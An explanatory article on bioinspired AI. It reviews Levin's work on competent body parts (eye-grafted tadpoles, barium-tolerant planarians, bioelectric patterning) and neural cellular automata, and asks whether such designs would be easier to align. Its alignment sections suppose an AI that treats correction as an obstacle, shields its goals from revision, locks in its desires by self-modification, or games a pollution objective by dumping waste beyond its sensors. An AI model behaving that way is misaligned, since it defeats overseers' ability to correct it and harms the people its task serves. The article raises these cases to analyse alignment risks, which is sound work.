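# Bioinspired AI and alignment: would systems built like living things be more adaptable, modular and easier to interpret?

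## What is a multiscale competency architecture?

A multiscale competency architecture is a system built in layers, each of which handles its own problems while serving the layer above. The term comes from Michael Levin, the Tufts University biologist who has done most to develop the idea. An animal's body is organized this way: molecules make up cells, cells make up tissues, and tissues make up organs. Living matter was regulating itself, repairing damage and surviving poisons long before nervous systems evolved. Bioinspired AI, meaning AI whose design borrows from living things, has had its greatest success with artificial neural networks, which loosely imitate nerve cells and underlie nearly all of today's leading systems. Some biologists and AI researchers think AI can borrow from more of biology than the brain. They argue that AI built in layers like a body would cope better with surprises,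 consist of parts that people can understand, and be easier to align with human purposes.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people they affect intend or would endorse. It is hard largely because developers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but a system that scores well may have learned something other than what its developers intended. Interpretability is the attempt to work out, from those numbers and the activity they produce, what the system is computing and why it gave one answer rather than another.

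The word "aligned" has a second meaning in this literature. Biologists call a body's cells aligned when they act so that the body reaches its own goals. This part-whole alignment is different from alignment with people and does not guarantee it. For example, a tiger's cells work together very well, but that does not make the tiger safe for other animals.

### Fixed goals, variable means

*Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) uses the term multiscale competency architecture for bodies whose cells, tissues and organs can each adjust to a disturbance, whether an injury from outside or a change within, and still complete their own tasks. The tasks differ from level to level. A cell adjusts its chemistry and gene activity, a tissue changes shape, and an animal moves. *Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) describes each level as working in its own "problem space", meaning the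 set of possible states it has to find its way through.

A multiscale competency architecture needs parts with competency, which is the ability to reach a target state in more than one way, including after a disturbance. Many machines have levels but lack such parts. A car contains an engine and the engine contains pistons, but a piston does not compensate for a crankshaft of the wrong length. The idea of competency goes back to the American psychologist William James. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) attributes to him the definition of intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". The paper gives the example of a thirsty person, who opens the refrigerator or asks a waiter, but if stranded on an island might light a fire to attract a passing ship.

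For simpler systems, the fixed goal is a setpoint, the state that a self-regulating system works to restore. Body temperature is a familiar example, and the shape of a limb is a less obvious one. When an axolotl (a kind of salamander) loses a leg, it grows a new one, and growth stops when the leg is complete.

Levin contrasts systems of this kind with the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which squares on a grid switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. A few simple rules produce shapes called gliders that move across the screen. Nothing in the simulation corrects a glider that goes wrong, and there is no straightforward way to work out which rules to change to make one move at a different angle. Redesigning an animal by editing its genes is difficult for the same reason, because genes specify proteins and the anatomy results from what billions of cells then do. A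 setpoint would offer a way around the problem, since a higher level, or an experimenter, could change the target and leave the parts to reach it by whatever means they have. This is mostly what Levin means when he writes that higher levels steer lower ones.

Levin compares such systems by their cognitive light cone, the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's light cone extends about as far as the local sugar concentration. Humans can work to stabilise world food prices in the coming century, a goal that extends beyond their own lifetimes. Groups of cells that share signals fall in between. A single cell regulates its own chemistry over microns and minutes, while a connected group can restore a whole limb. The light cone is more an illustration than a measurement. Pezzulo and Levin note that its dimensions need not grow together, since a honey bee navigates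 over long distances but plans only a short time ahead.

### The experiments

The case for competency in body parts rests on animals that experimenters have rearranged in ways evolution did not prepare them for. The most striking are tadpoles with eyes on their tails. Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017), in *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, transplanted eye tissue from one frog embryo to the rear of another and removed the recipient's own developing eyes. The grafts grew into well-formed eyes, each with a lens and a blood supply, but fewer than 5% sent nerve fibres into the host. The team therefore also raised some of the animals in a solution of zolmitriptan, a drug approved for human use that acts on serotonin receptors, and 40% of the grafts in those animals sent nerve fibres into the host.

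The researchers then put the tadpoles in a dish lit half red and half blue, and gave them a mild shock whenever they entered the red half. The colours swapped every five minutes, so a tadpole could not avoid shocks by staying in one spot. After six rounds of training, rest and testing, a tadpole counted as having learned if it spent less than 30% of its time in red over the last three tests. In a second experiment, the tadpoles swam above a screen showing a rotating pattern of triangles, and the researchers recorded whether they swam in the same direction as the pattern.

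| Tadpoles | Learned to avoid red | Followed the rotating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal eyes | 76% | 80% |
| Blinded, no graft | 5% | 38% |
| Blinded, eye graft | 11% | 32% |
| Blinded, eye graft and drug | 33% (8 of 24) | 57% |

The team checked 20 grafted animals and found no fibres running from the new eye to the brain. The signals presumably travelled through the spinal cord or the skin, but how the animals used them is unknown. An earlier version of the experiment had left the same question open. MIT Technology Review's *Scientists Create Tadpoles That See from Their Tails* (2013) reported that about 20% of the animals could use their grafted eyes, and according to Live Science's *A Tale of Wonky Eyes*, the six that saw well all had nerves running into the spine. Such signals may carry some marker showing that they came from an eye, but Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without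 Connection to Brain* (2013) described this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

Tadpoles with untreated grafts learned no better than tadpoles with no eyes, and even with the drug two thirds failed to learn, so Pezzulo and Levin overstate the result when they say that misplaced eyes simply "become functional". The learning test also had no group of blinded tadpoles that received the drug without a graft, so it does not fully rule out that the drug itself helped. But the drug is probably not a general aid to learning, because sighted tadpoles learned less often with it than without it. It is still remarkable that some animals learned using an eye in the wrong place with no direct connection to the brain, which none of their ancestors had needed to do.

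The second experiment used planarians, small flatworms that can regrow any part of their bodies. Barium chloride blocks the channels that let potassium out of cells, and it makes a planarian's head disintegrate. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium. Levin interprets this to mean that, although the worm has never encountered this poison, it picks out from tens of thousands of genes the few whose activity it needs to change.

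Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, examined those genes in individual worms. They kept 50 planarians in barium, each in its own dish. Some died; most lost their heads and regrew them. After 23 days the team measured gene activity in 12 survivors and compared them with intact worms that had never been exposed to barium. Of 39,721 genes, 69 were more active in the survivors and 63 less active. This is a small change for planarians; worms that had regrown from a tail fragment in plain water differed from the intact ones in 1,853 genes. Several of the more active genes are related to channels and pumps for other ions, as expected if cells were compensating for blocked potassium channels. Others belong to the immune system and may only reflect bacteria feeding on the rotting head. An earlier study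 from the same laboratory had not separated the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head. The distinction matters because 42 of the 132 changed genes also changed in the worms that regrew from tails.

So the response is real and narrow, but it is unclear whether the worm *searches* for it. Measuring gene activity kills the worm, so nobody has tracked it in a single animal from poisoning to recovery. The 12 worms, all from one clone, fell into a group of ten and a group of two, and Kapsetaki and colleagues call even that division only suggestive because the second group is so small. Convergence on one or two solutions could mean that cells explore and keep arriving at the same ones. It could equally mean that planarians have a general-purpose response to disturbed ion balance that evolved for other reasons and happens to work on barium.

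The newt experiment dates from the 1940s, when the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser produced salamanders and newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which gave them larger cells. John Wallingford writes in *What determines cell size?* that the animals and their organs stayed roughly the normal size because they contained fewer cells. Levin's favourite example is the kidney tubule. According to his *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), a cross-section of a newt's tubule normally shows a ring of eight to ten cells around an open channel. When the cells are larger, fewer of them make up the ring, and when they are enormous, a single cell bends around on itself and still leaves a channel in the middle. The single cell is important to the argument because it produces the same shape by a different mechanism. Several cells can form a ring by sticking to their neighbours, whereas one cell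 has to bend its internal skeleton.

Fankhauser's result can also be explained without assuming that any part of the embryo compares the leg with a target. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* (2025) points out that signalling chemicals spread through an embryo and thin out over a distance that depends on how fast they diffuse. If these gradients mark where a leg begins and ends, the leg will be the same length whether its cells are large or small. Size regulation is also imperfect. Frogs with three sets of chromosomes have fewer, larger neurons, but *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* (2026) finds that their brains are slightly larger than normal, and leaves open whether anything in the embryo actively senses brain size.

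The last case is from 1956, when the embryologist N. Farinella-Ferruzza reported that a tail transplanted to the flank of an amphibian had turned into something like a limb. Levin emphasizes this result because the cells at the tip of the grafted tail had normal immediate neighbours, so if they became part of a limb, the cause must lie in the larger body plan. The result deserves less weight than the others because a salamander's flank can sprout an extra limb when quite different tissues are grafted there, so the limb might have come from the host's own cells. A modern repeat that labelled the cells of the graft, as Blackiston and colleagues labelled theirs, could rule this out.

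### How voltage guides what a body builds

If tissues work towards a target shape, something has to hold the target. Levin's main candidate is electrical, and the mechanism has several steps.

A multiscale competency architecture starts with the single cell. Ion channels are pores in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms such as potassium, sodium and calcium pass. Because the concentrations of these atoms differ inside and outside the cell, a voltage builds up across the membrane. Every cell has this voltage, as *Mechanisms Underlying Influence of Bioelectricity in Development* (2022) explains. Nerve and muscle cells use rapid changes in it to send signals and to contract. In other cells it changes slowly, and its resting level varies with the type of cell. Mature cells tend to be more negative inside than stem cells.

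Cells share their voltages through gap junctions, channels that connect neighbouring cells directly and let ions flow between them. Voltages even out across regions where the junctions are open, while closed junctions divide the tissue into smaller, electrically separate patches. This creates a pattern of higher and lower voltages across the body. According to *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, slow changes in these voltages regulate whether cells divide, move, specialise or die, and the larger pattern helps to set the head-to-tail axis and start organ formation.

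Pai, Aw and colleagues tested this on eyes in *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*. In a normal frog embryo, a cluster of cells at the front of the future nervous system becomes strongly polarised and marks where the eyes will form. When the researchers reduced the polarisation there, the eyes came out malformed. When they altered the voltage of cells elsewhere in the embryo, well-formed extra eyes appeared, some of them far outside the region that normally produces eyes. The voltage affects how much calcium enters the cells through calcium channels, and this in turn affects the genes that start eye development. The voltage works as a trigger and contains no description of a lens or a retina, which the cells build themselves.

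In the flatworm version, the change also lasts. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off planarians and kept the middle pieces for up to three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% grew a head at each end and 72% grew into ordinary-looking worms. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, but when the researchers later cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms and left the trunks in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again.

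When the team cut 155 of the ordinary-looking worms in plain water, 23% grew two heads, almost the same share as in the first round. These worms had matched untreated worms in their tissues, in the activity of the main head-and-tail genes and in the distribution of their stem cells, but their voltage pattern was different. Durant and colleagues conclude that this pattern stores what the worm will build after its next injury. The electrical state can also override gene activity that is already under way. Two days after cutting, a gene typical of tails was active at the rear ends of untreated pieces. When the octanol treatment began only at that point, the gene's activity had vanished in three of ten worms by day five and weakened in three more.

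Besides targeting gap junctions, researchers can change what a flatworm regrows by using drugs that alter the voltage of its cells. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes worms that grew two heads after a drug depolarised their cells (made them less negative inside), and others that grew none after a different drug made their cells more negative by blocking an ion pump. Durant and colleagues used the same pump blocker to return two-headed worms to the one-headed form. None of these experiments changed the worms' DNA.

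However, the control is crude. The experimenters could set the odds of a second head but could not choose which worm would grow one. The voltage-sensitive dye shows only the outermost few layers of cells, so researchers must infer the pattern deeper in the body. Apart from the old amphibian grafts and Fankhauser's work, nearly all of the evidence so far comes from Levin's laboratory and its collaborators.

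### Do cells have goals?

People easily slip from saying that tissue returns to a certain shape to saying that it *wants* to, and biologists disagree about how much of this language to take literally. Newman, Benítez and colleagues describe a range of views in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*. At one end is the view that agency is only apparent, and that people speak of a cell acting on its own behalf because they do not yet know all the causes of its behaviour. At the other is the view that organisms, down to single cells, can do things that prior physical causes do not fully determine.

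Newman and colleagues are open to the idea that cells have real agency, but they have reservations about embryos. They argue that much of what looks purposeful is physically inevitable. Cells of differing stickiness in an early embryo, for example, sort themselves into separate layers much as a ball rolls down a slope. Other processes do run towards a useful end, but automatically, because evolution shaped them to. Newman and colleagues put embryonic development in this second group, along with muscle contraction and the copying of DNA. They reserve the word agency for behaviour that is in some sense optional, such as a slime mould finding its way through a maze or a sparrow pursuing a mate. When a bird embryo forms its segments, neither the cells nor the embryo choose to do so. On this view, a newt that builds a kidney tubule from a single giant cell is not acting as an agent, even though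 the process is reliable and looks clever.

Some theorists have tried to give the levels of a body a mathematical footing with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Write $\mu$ for the states inside, $\eta$ for the states outside and $b$ for the blanket between them. The condition is

$$p(\mu,\eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b),$$

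which means that to someone who already knows the state of the blanket, the inside reveals nothing more about the outside. For a cell, the membrane with its channels and receptors would play this role. Michael Kirchhoff, Karl Friston and colleagues proposed in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that organisms consist of blankets nested within blankets, around cells, organs and the whole body, and that one can describe whatever lies inside a blanket as inferring the state of the world outside and acting on it. Every level would then have something like beliefs and goals more or less by construction.

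*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, 2022) explains the flaw in the nested-blanket argument. A Markov blanket in the original sense is part of a statistical model, and its position depends on which variables the modeller includes. The nested-blanket argument treats it as a physical boundary in the world, which the mathematics does not justify. A modeller can find blankets around many things that nobody would call agents, so finding one at each level of a body is poor evidence that each level has goals.

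Levin's own defence relies less on the mathematics than on what an experimenter can do. He uses "goal" in the engineer's sense, in which a thermostat has one, and Pezzulo and Levin say that a system need not be aware of such a goal to have it. The test is whether describing tissue as having goals helps experimenters find interventions that work. If tissue has a setpoint, an experimenter should be able to change it and let the tissue reach the new one, without having to direct each cell.

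The two-headed planarians pass that test because a brief treatment permanently changed what the body rebuilt, and nobody had to specify how to make a head. But Durant and colleagues also describe the voltage pattern as a switch with two stable positions, and a switch can work without goals. Fankhauser's salamanders do not bear on the test because he changed the cells and not the target, and chemical gradients may explain the result. Talk of goals is therefore most useful where someone has changed the target, and there it supports a claim about control. The hopes for AI depend on that claim but do not require that cells want anything.

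### Life-inspired and brain-inspired AI

Brain-inspired AI is modelled on nervous systems. In a standard artificial neural network, engineers lay out many simple units and training adjusts the connections among them. In most systems, the connections then stay fixed during use. Life-inspired AI is modelled on the way living matter in general organises itself; nerves are a late special case of this. Pezzulo and Levin propose five principles for it: the parts have some autonomy at every scale; the system grows by assembling components that are themselves active; it keeps rebuilding its abilities instead of finishing them once; it exploits the physical constraints of having a body; and signals run throughout it, so that order can arise from below and goals can act from above. Their paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to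 work on this non-neural kind of bio-inspired AI.

The two approaches overlap in practice. A neural cellular automaton, one of the main experimental systems in this field, is a grid of identical cells in which the same small neural network updates every cell, using information only from that cell's neighbours. It takes the neural network from brain-inspired AI and arranges the cells as in an embryo. The approaches differ in what engineers require of the smallest parts. A unit in a standard network adds up its inputs and passes on a number. It has no state of its own to restore, and if someone deletes it from a finished network, no neighbour divides to replace it.

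## Why might AI built this way be easier to align?

The hope that life-inspired AI would be easier to align depends on four claims. Different authors defend different ones, and the argument is easiest to judge with all of them in view:

1. Living systems reach their goals reliably through parts that organise themselves and cooperate.
2. Engineers can build the principles behind this into machines.
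3. Such machines would be more adaptable, more modular and easier to interpret than today's AI.
4. Those properties, together with cooperation that the machines learn, would make alignment with people easier.

Testing the claim about biology requires disturbing an organism and checking, against controls, whether its parts still reach their target. Experiments on tadpoles, flatworms and newts have done this, and they support a modest version of the claim, in which some parts still reach their target, but not every time.

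To show that a biological principle carries over to machines, researchers need to compare a working machine that uses the principle with a version that doesn't. Otherwise they can't tell whether the machine works because of the principle or because it is a well-trained neural network.

A system could be adaptable, modular or interpretable without having the other two properties, so researchers would need to test each one separately, comparing a bioinspired system with a conventional system of similar ability. They would measure adaptability by how well each system works after kinds of damage that were absent from its training, modularity by whether engineers can replace one part without disrupting the rest, and interpretability by whether a person who has inspected the system can predict what it will do.

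The argument is weakest where it moves from these properties to alignment. A system can be good at reaching goals without having the goals people intend, and alignment is mostly about which goals it has. A flatworm that regrows its head in barium has overcome an obstacle, and for an AI with the wrong goal, a person trying to correct it is an obstacle too. Greater adaptability could therefore make a misaligned system harder to stop. Modularity and interpretability are more promising, because they might help people find a wrong goal and replace it. Direct evidence that such systems are easier to align would have to show that they take on the goals people intend and keep accepting correction as they become more capable.

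### Five principles from living things

Pezzulo and Levin present their five design principles as a way to build more capable machines. When they write about alignment, they nearly always mean part-whole alignment, and they do not argue that their machines would be safer for people. Levin's laboratory receives funding from Astonishing Labs, which is a reason to want tests from researchers with no stake in the approach.

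Pezzulo and Levin start with autonomy. A bacterium has to find food from the outset, without anyone choosing what it learns from. Developers of generative AI, by contrast, choose the training data, define the tasks, judge success and sometimes alter the architecture during training. Even in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, designers often shape the reward carefully. Pezzulo and Levin want machines that seek out their own experiences, keep learning from them, and generate and sustain their own goals. They acknowledge that the gap is narrowing, for example through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, but they think AI still lacks any link between learning and the need to stay alive.

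This principle seems to make alignment harder, because a machine that sets its own goals may set ones that nobody wants. Pezzulo and Levin address this risk only by saying that autonomy raises "important ethical considerations". They also note that organisms protect their most basic goals from revision. In a machine, that protection would be welcome if the goals were right but dangerous if they were wrong.

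Bodies also grow out of parts that are themselves active, and they add new abilities on top of old ones. Pezzulo and Levin compare an animal's defensive brain circuits to the walls of a medieval castle, with each layer handling threats at a different distance. An AI built like this would consist of semi-autonomous components that combine into larger ones, and each new skill would draw on earlier skills. Pezzulo and Levin argue that most present systems instead impose one central intelligence on passive hardware and learn each task in isolation. That describes many robots better than it describes large language models, which learn many skills in a single training run. Some modular robots can already assemble themselves, but people still make the modules and decide what each one is for.

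The third principle is continuous rebuilding. Organisms replace their parts throughout life, and the same genome can produce quite different structures. For example, signals from a parasitic wasp can make an oak grow a gall instead of a flat leaf. An AI built this way could repair itself and revise its models, its memories and even its goals, within protected limits. Today's networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and people normally set their architecture and training objective. Pezzulo and Levin blame this fragility partly on the assumption that each internal state of a machine has one correct meaning. In a body, the same signal can have different meanings in different subsystems, and those meanings can change as the body does.

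They acknowledge that if a machine keeps changing both its program and the hardware that runs it, it becomes unclear "how to reliably evaluate or control the resulting system". This is a serious problem for alignment, because safety testing assumes that the system people use is the same one they tested.

Living things also make use of physical constraints. Certain walking robots do too, and need no active control because gravity and the shape of their bodies produce the walking motion. The nearest equivalents in AI are neuromorphic chips, which imitate the energy efficiency of nerve cells, and physics-informed neural networks, whose designers build physical laws into the training. Pezzulo and Levin say that both remain marginal. They argue that constraints are useful even for digital machines, which could avoid many biological limits because they have plenty of energy and can be copied at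 will. Their reason is that constraints narrow the range of solutions a system has to consider. This may make a machine more efficient and more predictable, but it does little for alignment, because harmful plans can obey the laws of physics too.

Pervasive signalling has the most to offer alignment. Signals among cells let a whole tissue hold a setpoint and can also spread a new one. When researchers alter only a few cells in a frog embryo to produce an extra eye, those cells recruit untreated neighbours to help build it. An AI that worked this way would take a goal at its top level and adjust its lower levels to suit, so people would have a definite place to set the goal. According to Pezzulo and Levin, designers of most current networks fix the connections and apply the same learning rule everywhere, which leaves little room for a global goal to change what the parts do. Their claim is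 somewhat overstated for language models, since an instruction at the start of a text can change how the model handles everything after it. But the units of such a model have no goals of their own for an instruction to redirect.

Parts with their own goals can defect, meaning that they pursue those goals at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do. Pezzulo and Levin observe that "robot cancer" is not a problem yet because engineers give the parts of their machines very little autonomy, and that this could change. Building an AI from competent parts with their own goals risks a kind of failure that present systems largely avoid.

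### Context, hierarchy and trial and error

*Bio-inspired AI* (Dehghani and Levin, 2024) made a similar case earlier but gives more attention to how a complicated system stays stable. Nima Dehghani works at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research.

*Beyond Neural Imitation*, a companion essay (Dehghani, 2024), explains that AI developers usually treat context as extra input, such as a longer prompt. In a body, context changes how the input is interpreted. The same chemical cue can make a cell divide, specialise, move or die, depending on the state of the cell and the tissue around it. Higher levels of organisation steer lower ones partly by setting this context.

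In polycomputing, one physical process performs several computations at once, depending on which other part reads it. A single protein may take part in metabolism, carry signals and support the cell's structure. Polycomputing makes good use of scarce material, but it is a reason to doubt that life-inspired AI would be easier to interpret, because an engineer who knows what a part does for one reader may still not know what it does for the others. Dehghani accepts that biological modules overlap and change roles, unlike the cleanly separated modules a software engineer would choose.

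The argument for hierarchy comes from the economist Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. Tempus assembles each watch in one go and has to start again after any interruption. Hora builds small modules and joins them, so an interruption costs only the module in hand. The difference is enormous. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts and there is a 1% chance of interruption at each one. Tempus finishes a watch with probability

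$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about once in 23,000 attempts, while Hora completes a ten-part module about nine times in ten. Dehghani and Levin add a result from Mark Gardner and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who found that large systems tend to become unstable when too many of their parts affect one another. Both arguments give good reasons for a complex system to have modules. Neither shows that a person could understand the modules.

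Ashby also argued for trial and error, because many parts searching in parallel can solve problems far too large for a search through every combination. Twenty on-off switches that must all be in the right position have $2^{20}$ combinations, more than a million, but if each switch can detect when it is right, none needs more than two tries. This shows how competent parts can help, but the method fails when the right position for one switch depends on all the others.

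Dehghani and Levin support the proposal with case studies that are weaker evidence for it than the two suggest. Convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by detecting simple features and combining them into complex ones, are a real success of biological inspiration. But their designers borrowed from the visual cortex, so they are evidence for the brain-inspired tradition that Dehghani and Levin want to move beyond. Xenobots, small moving robots that can recover from damage, are made of living frog cells. They show what cells can do in a new arrangement, but not whether anyone can get the same from silicon. The third case compares the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to the way that brain cells called astrocytes interact with neurons. Here Dehghani and Levin list benefits that future systems "could" have.

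Dehghani and Levin warn that engineers would struggle to reproduce the many levels of organisation in living things, and that the dependence on context that makes organisms flexible would make large artificial versions hard to build. They also warn that designers who follow biology too strictly risk overfitting, by copying features that matter only to the particular organism. They write that "biology should inspire, not constrain, AI design." Dehghani also describes the opposite mistake of taking a vague metaphor from biology and dropping whatever made the original work. For example, calling a network "neural" does not give it the abilities of a brain. Engineers who heed both warnings would still need a way to sort the essential features from the accidents of evolution, and only experiments that remove features one at a time are likely to provide it.

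Dehghani and Levin make only one brief claim about alignment with people. In a list of expected benefits for language models, they write that an AI which understands context and causality would be "better equipped to align with human values and norms". Understanding helps, since a system that misunderstands people will often fail them, but a swindler also understands other people's values and has no motive to respect them. The companion essay makes no claim about alignment with people. The arguments that such AI would be more capable therefore come mostly from Levin and his co-authors, while the explicit arguments that it would be easier to align come from others, including the company Softmax, which wants agents to learn to share goals, and researchers who start from the brain.

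### Borrowing human motives from the brain

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) claim an alignment benefit in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. They start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. They reason that if intelligence does not bring good goals with it, engineers should design the two together and model both on human psychology.

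Sarma and colleagues suggest dividing human values into three layers. The oldest consists of reward systems common to all mammals, which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp classified as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. The second consists of distinctively human elaborations on these, such as family membership, storytelling and gift-giving. The third is what people have made of their values through thousands of years of reflection and culture. An AI that started with this outline would need fewer examples to learn what people want, so it would have fewer chances to do harm while learning. They give the example of a waste-management system that is told to reduce pollution and responds by dumping waste just beyond the range of its sensors. A system with better starting assumptions about human values might not need to be told that this is unacceptable.

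The proposal conflates an AI that knows about human drives with one that has them. The list of mammalian drives includes rage and fear, which an AI should understand but few people would want it to feel. The proposal also suggests that a humanlike architecture might make an AI's decisions more transparent, but it includes no test of this.

In parallel, they want researchers to simulate simple animals, starting with a roundworm that has only 302 neurons and moving on to fruit flies and zebrafish. Researchers could then run AI safety tests on the simulated animals. For example, they might compare how prone different species are to addiction, which resembles an AI exploiting a flaw in its reward, and then test whether adding modules makes the animals less prone to it. The paper is a position paper with no experiments, and it acknowledges that the plan faces a large obstacle because many findings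 in biology and psychology fail to replicate. It proposes repeating the most important studies as a next step. Others have since drawn up a much longer roadmap for using neuroscience in AI safety.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, offers a more specific account of where human motives come from. He divides the brain into two parts, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, contains almost no knowledge at birth and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and provides the reward signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns to pursue. Squirrels and humans have learning subsystems with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another because their steering subsystems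 reward different things.

The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a reputation, so Byrnes has to explain how a mistake in front of an admired scientist can cause shame. He proposes a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from the learning subsystem and learns to predict a particular innate response, such as crying or laughing. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken. For example, a baby laughs when it detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. Over the years, the assessor for laughter learns to detect the same mixture in jokes and awkward conversations, so an old reflex becomes attached to ideas that evolution could not have built into it.

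Some evidence supports this picture. The hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in a mouse's brain, and Byrnes's theory would put the complicated innate machinery in these regions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, which suggests many specialised teaching signals. But these findings fit any theory with a rich set of innate rewards, not just one with Thought Assessors, and Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

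A brain-like AI might be easier to align because its motives would have an identifiable source. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes a slot in the source code for the reward function, where programmers can put whatever they like. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything human minds can.) Good motives will not appear by themselves. If the programmers of MuZero, a game-playing system, set its reward permanently to zero, it would make random moves forever, but "it won't start fighting for justice". In Levin's architecture, by contrast, the parts have goals at every level, so designers would have to get many sets of goals right or find a signal that reliably brings the parts into line.

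Nobody yet knows which drives to build into a brain-like AI. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* sets out two options. Programmers could aim for a particular motive, such as doing what a supervisor asks, or they could work out the circuits behind human social instincts and install an edited version, with more compassion and less desire for power. Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about copying the instincts, since they sometimes produce kindness in humans. But the copy would probably be incomplete, and some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. The AI would also have no human childhood and might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person, so nobody could infer its behaviour simply from how people behave.

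Byrnes also argues that a good upbringing cannot replace the right innate drives, which matters for the hope that machines could learn to cooperate. He notes that people who raise wolves or chimpanzees as family members sometimes get badly hurt. A brain-like AI would keep learning after it left its training environment, so the habits it acquired there might not last if other behaviour suited its drives better. He thinks upbringing could still matter, because an AI might take irreversible actions, or modify itself to lock in its early desires, before it had time to change. His argument means that cooperation during training is weak evidence of cooperation afterwards, though it does not show that learned cooperation must fail.

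Byrnes also doubts that easier interpretation would be enough to solve alignment. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he calls it a red herring whether a brain-like AI would be easier to understand than a language model. Some of what it learned might be hard to describe, like the instincts of a charismatic salesperson. Even if researchers could understand any single item, there would be millions, and they would keep changing as the system learned. A company that repeatedly paused its AI to check them could lose out to a less careful competitor. Byrnes still wants interpretability as one part of a safety plan, but he objects to relying on it alone. That objection applies just as much to a machine modelled on cells and tissues, especially one that continuously rebuilds itself.

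## Are systems made of competent parts more adaptable?

Adaptability is the easiest of the claimed benefits to test, because an experimenter can damage a system and measure how well it recovers. But adaptability can also mean working in conditions absent from the system's training, or learning a new task quickly. A system that is good at one of these three abilities may be poor at the others. Nearly all the experiments are small computer simulations, and many use neural cellular automata.

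### How a neural cellular automaton works

Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, trained a typical neural cellular automaton to draw a lizard emoji on a grid of 72 by 72 cells. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity. The other 12 are hidden and have no preset meaning, so the cells can use them as memory or to pass signals. A cell counts as alive if it or any of its eight neighbours is more than 10% opaque, and the program resets a dead cell's numbers to zero.

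The grid then changes in steps:

1. For each of its 16 numbers, a cell takes in its own value and two estimates of how that value changes across the three-by-three block around it, one from left to right and one from top to bottom. This makes 48 inputs.
2. A small neural network, identical in every cell, turns the 48 inputs into 16 changes.
3. The cell adds the changes to its numbers. A random share of the cells (20% in most of these experiments) skips each step, so the cells cannot rely on a common clock.

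If $s_i(t)$ stands for the numbers in cell $i$ at step $t$, and $N_i(t)$ for what the cell takes in from its neighbourhood, then a cell that does not skip the step follows the rule

$$s_i(t+1) = s_i(t) + f_\theta(N_i(t)),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the shared network and $\theta$ its roughly 8,000 adjustable parameters.

Training starts from a single live cell. The program runs the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, compares the colours on the grid with the lizard, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. After 10,000 rounds, the automaton grows a lizard in about 50 steps. No cell receives its coordinates. *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (2026) explains that the cells in a standard neural cellular automaton have to infer everything about their position while the pattern develops. The network doesn't change after training,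 so the lizard can then adapt only through changes in the numbers its cells hold.

### Regrowth after damage

The method comes from *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration between three Google researchers and Levin. The researchers trained three groups of automata. They trained the first only to grow the pattern. When these automata were left running, some patterns exploded, some decayed, and a few stayed almost stable or even regrew missing parts. The second group had to hold the pattern for a long time, and these automata often regrew missing parts without being trained to. For the third group, the researchers damaged the patterns during training, which made regrowth much stronger.

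The second group is the most interesting because its ability was a by-product. An automaton that holds its pattern for a long time has to keep correcting small errors, and a cut is a large error of the same kind. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025), Sebastian Risi, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, also attributes the ability to cells updating at random moments, which makes training favour rules that can cope with disorder.

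In the third group, the designers trained the systems to have the ability. Later work has also needed such training. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes automata that repair damaged textures, such as stripes, after a specially adapted training procedure. Their repairs become less reliable as the damaged area grows.

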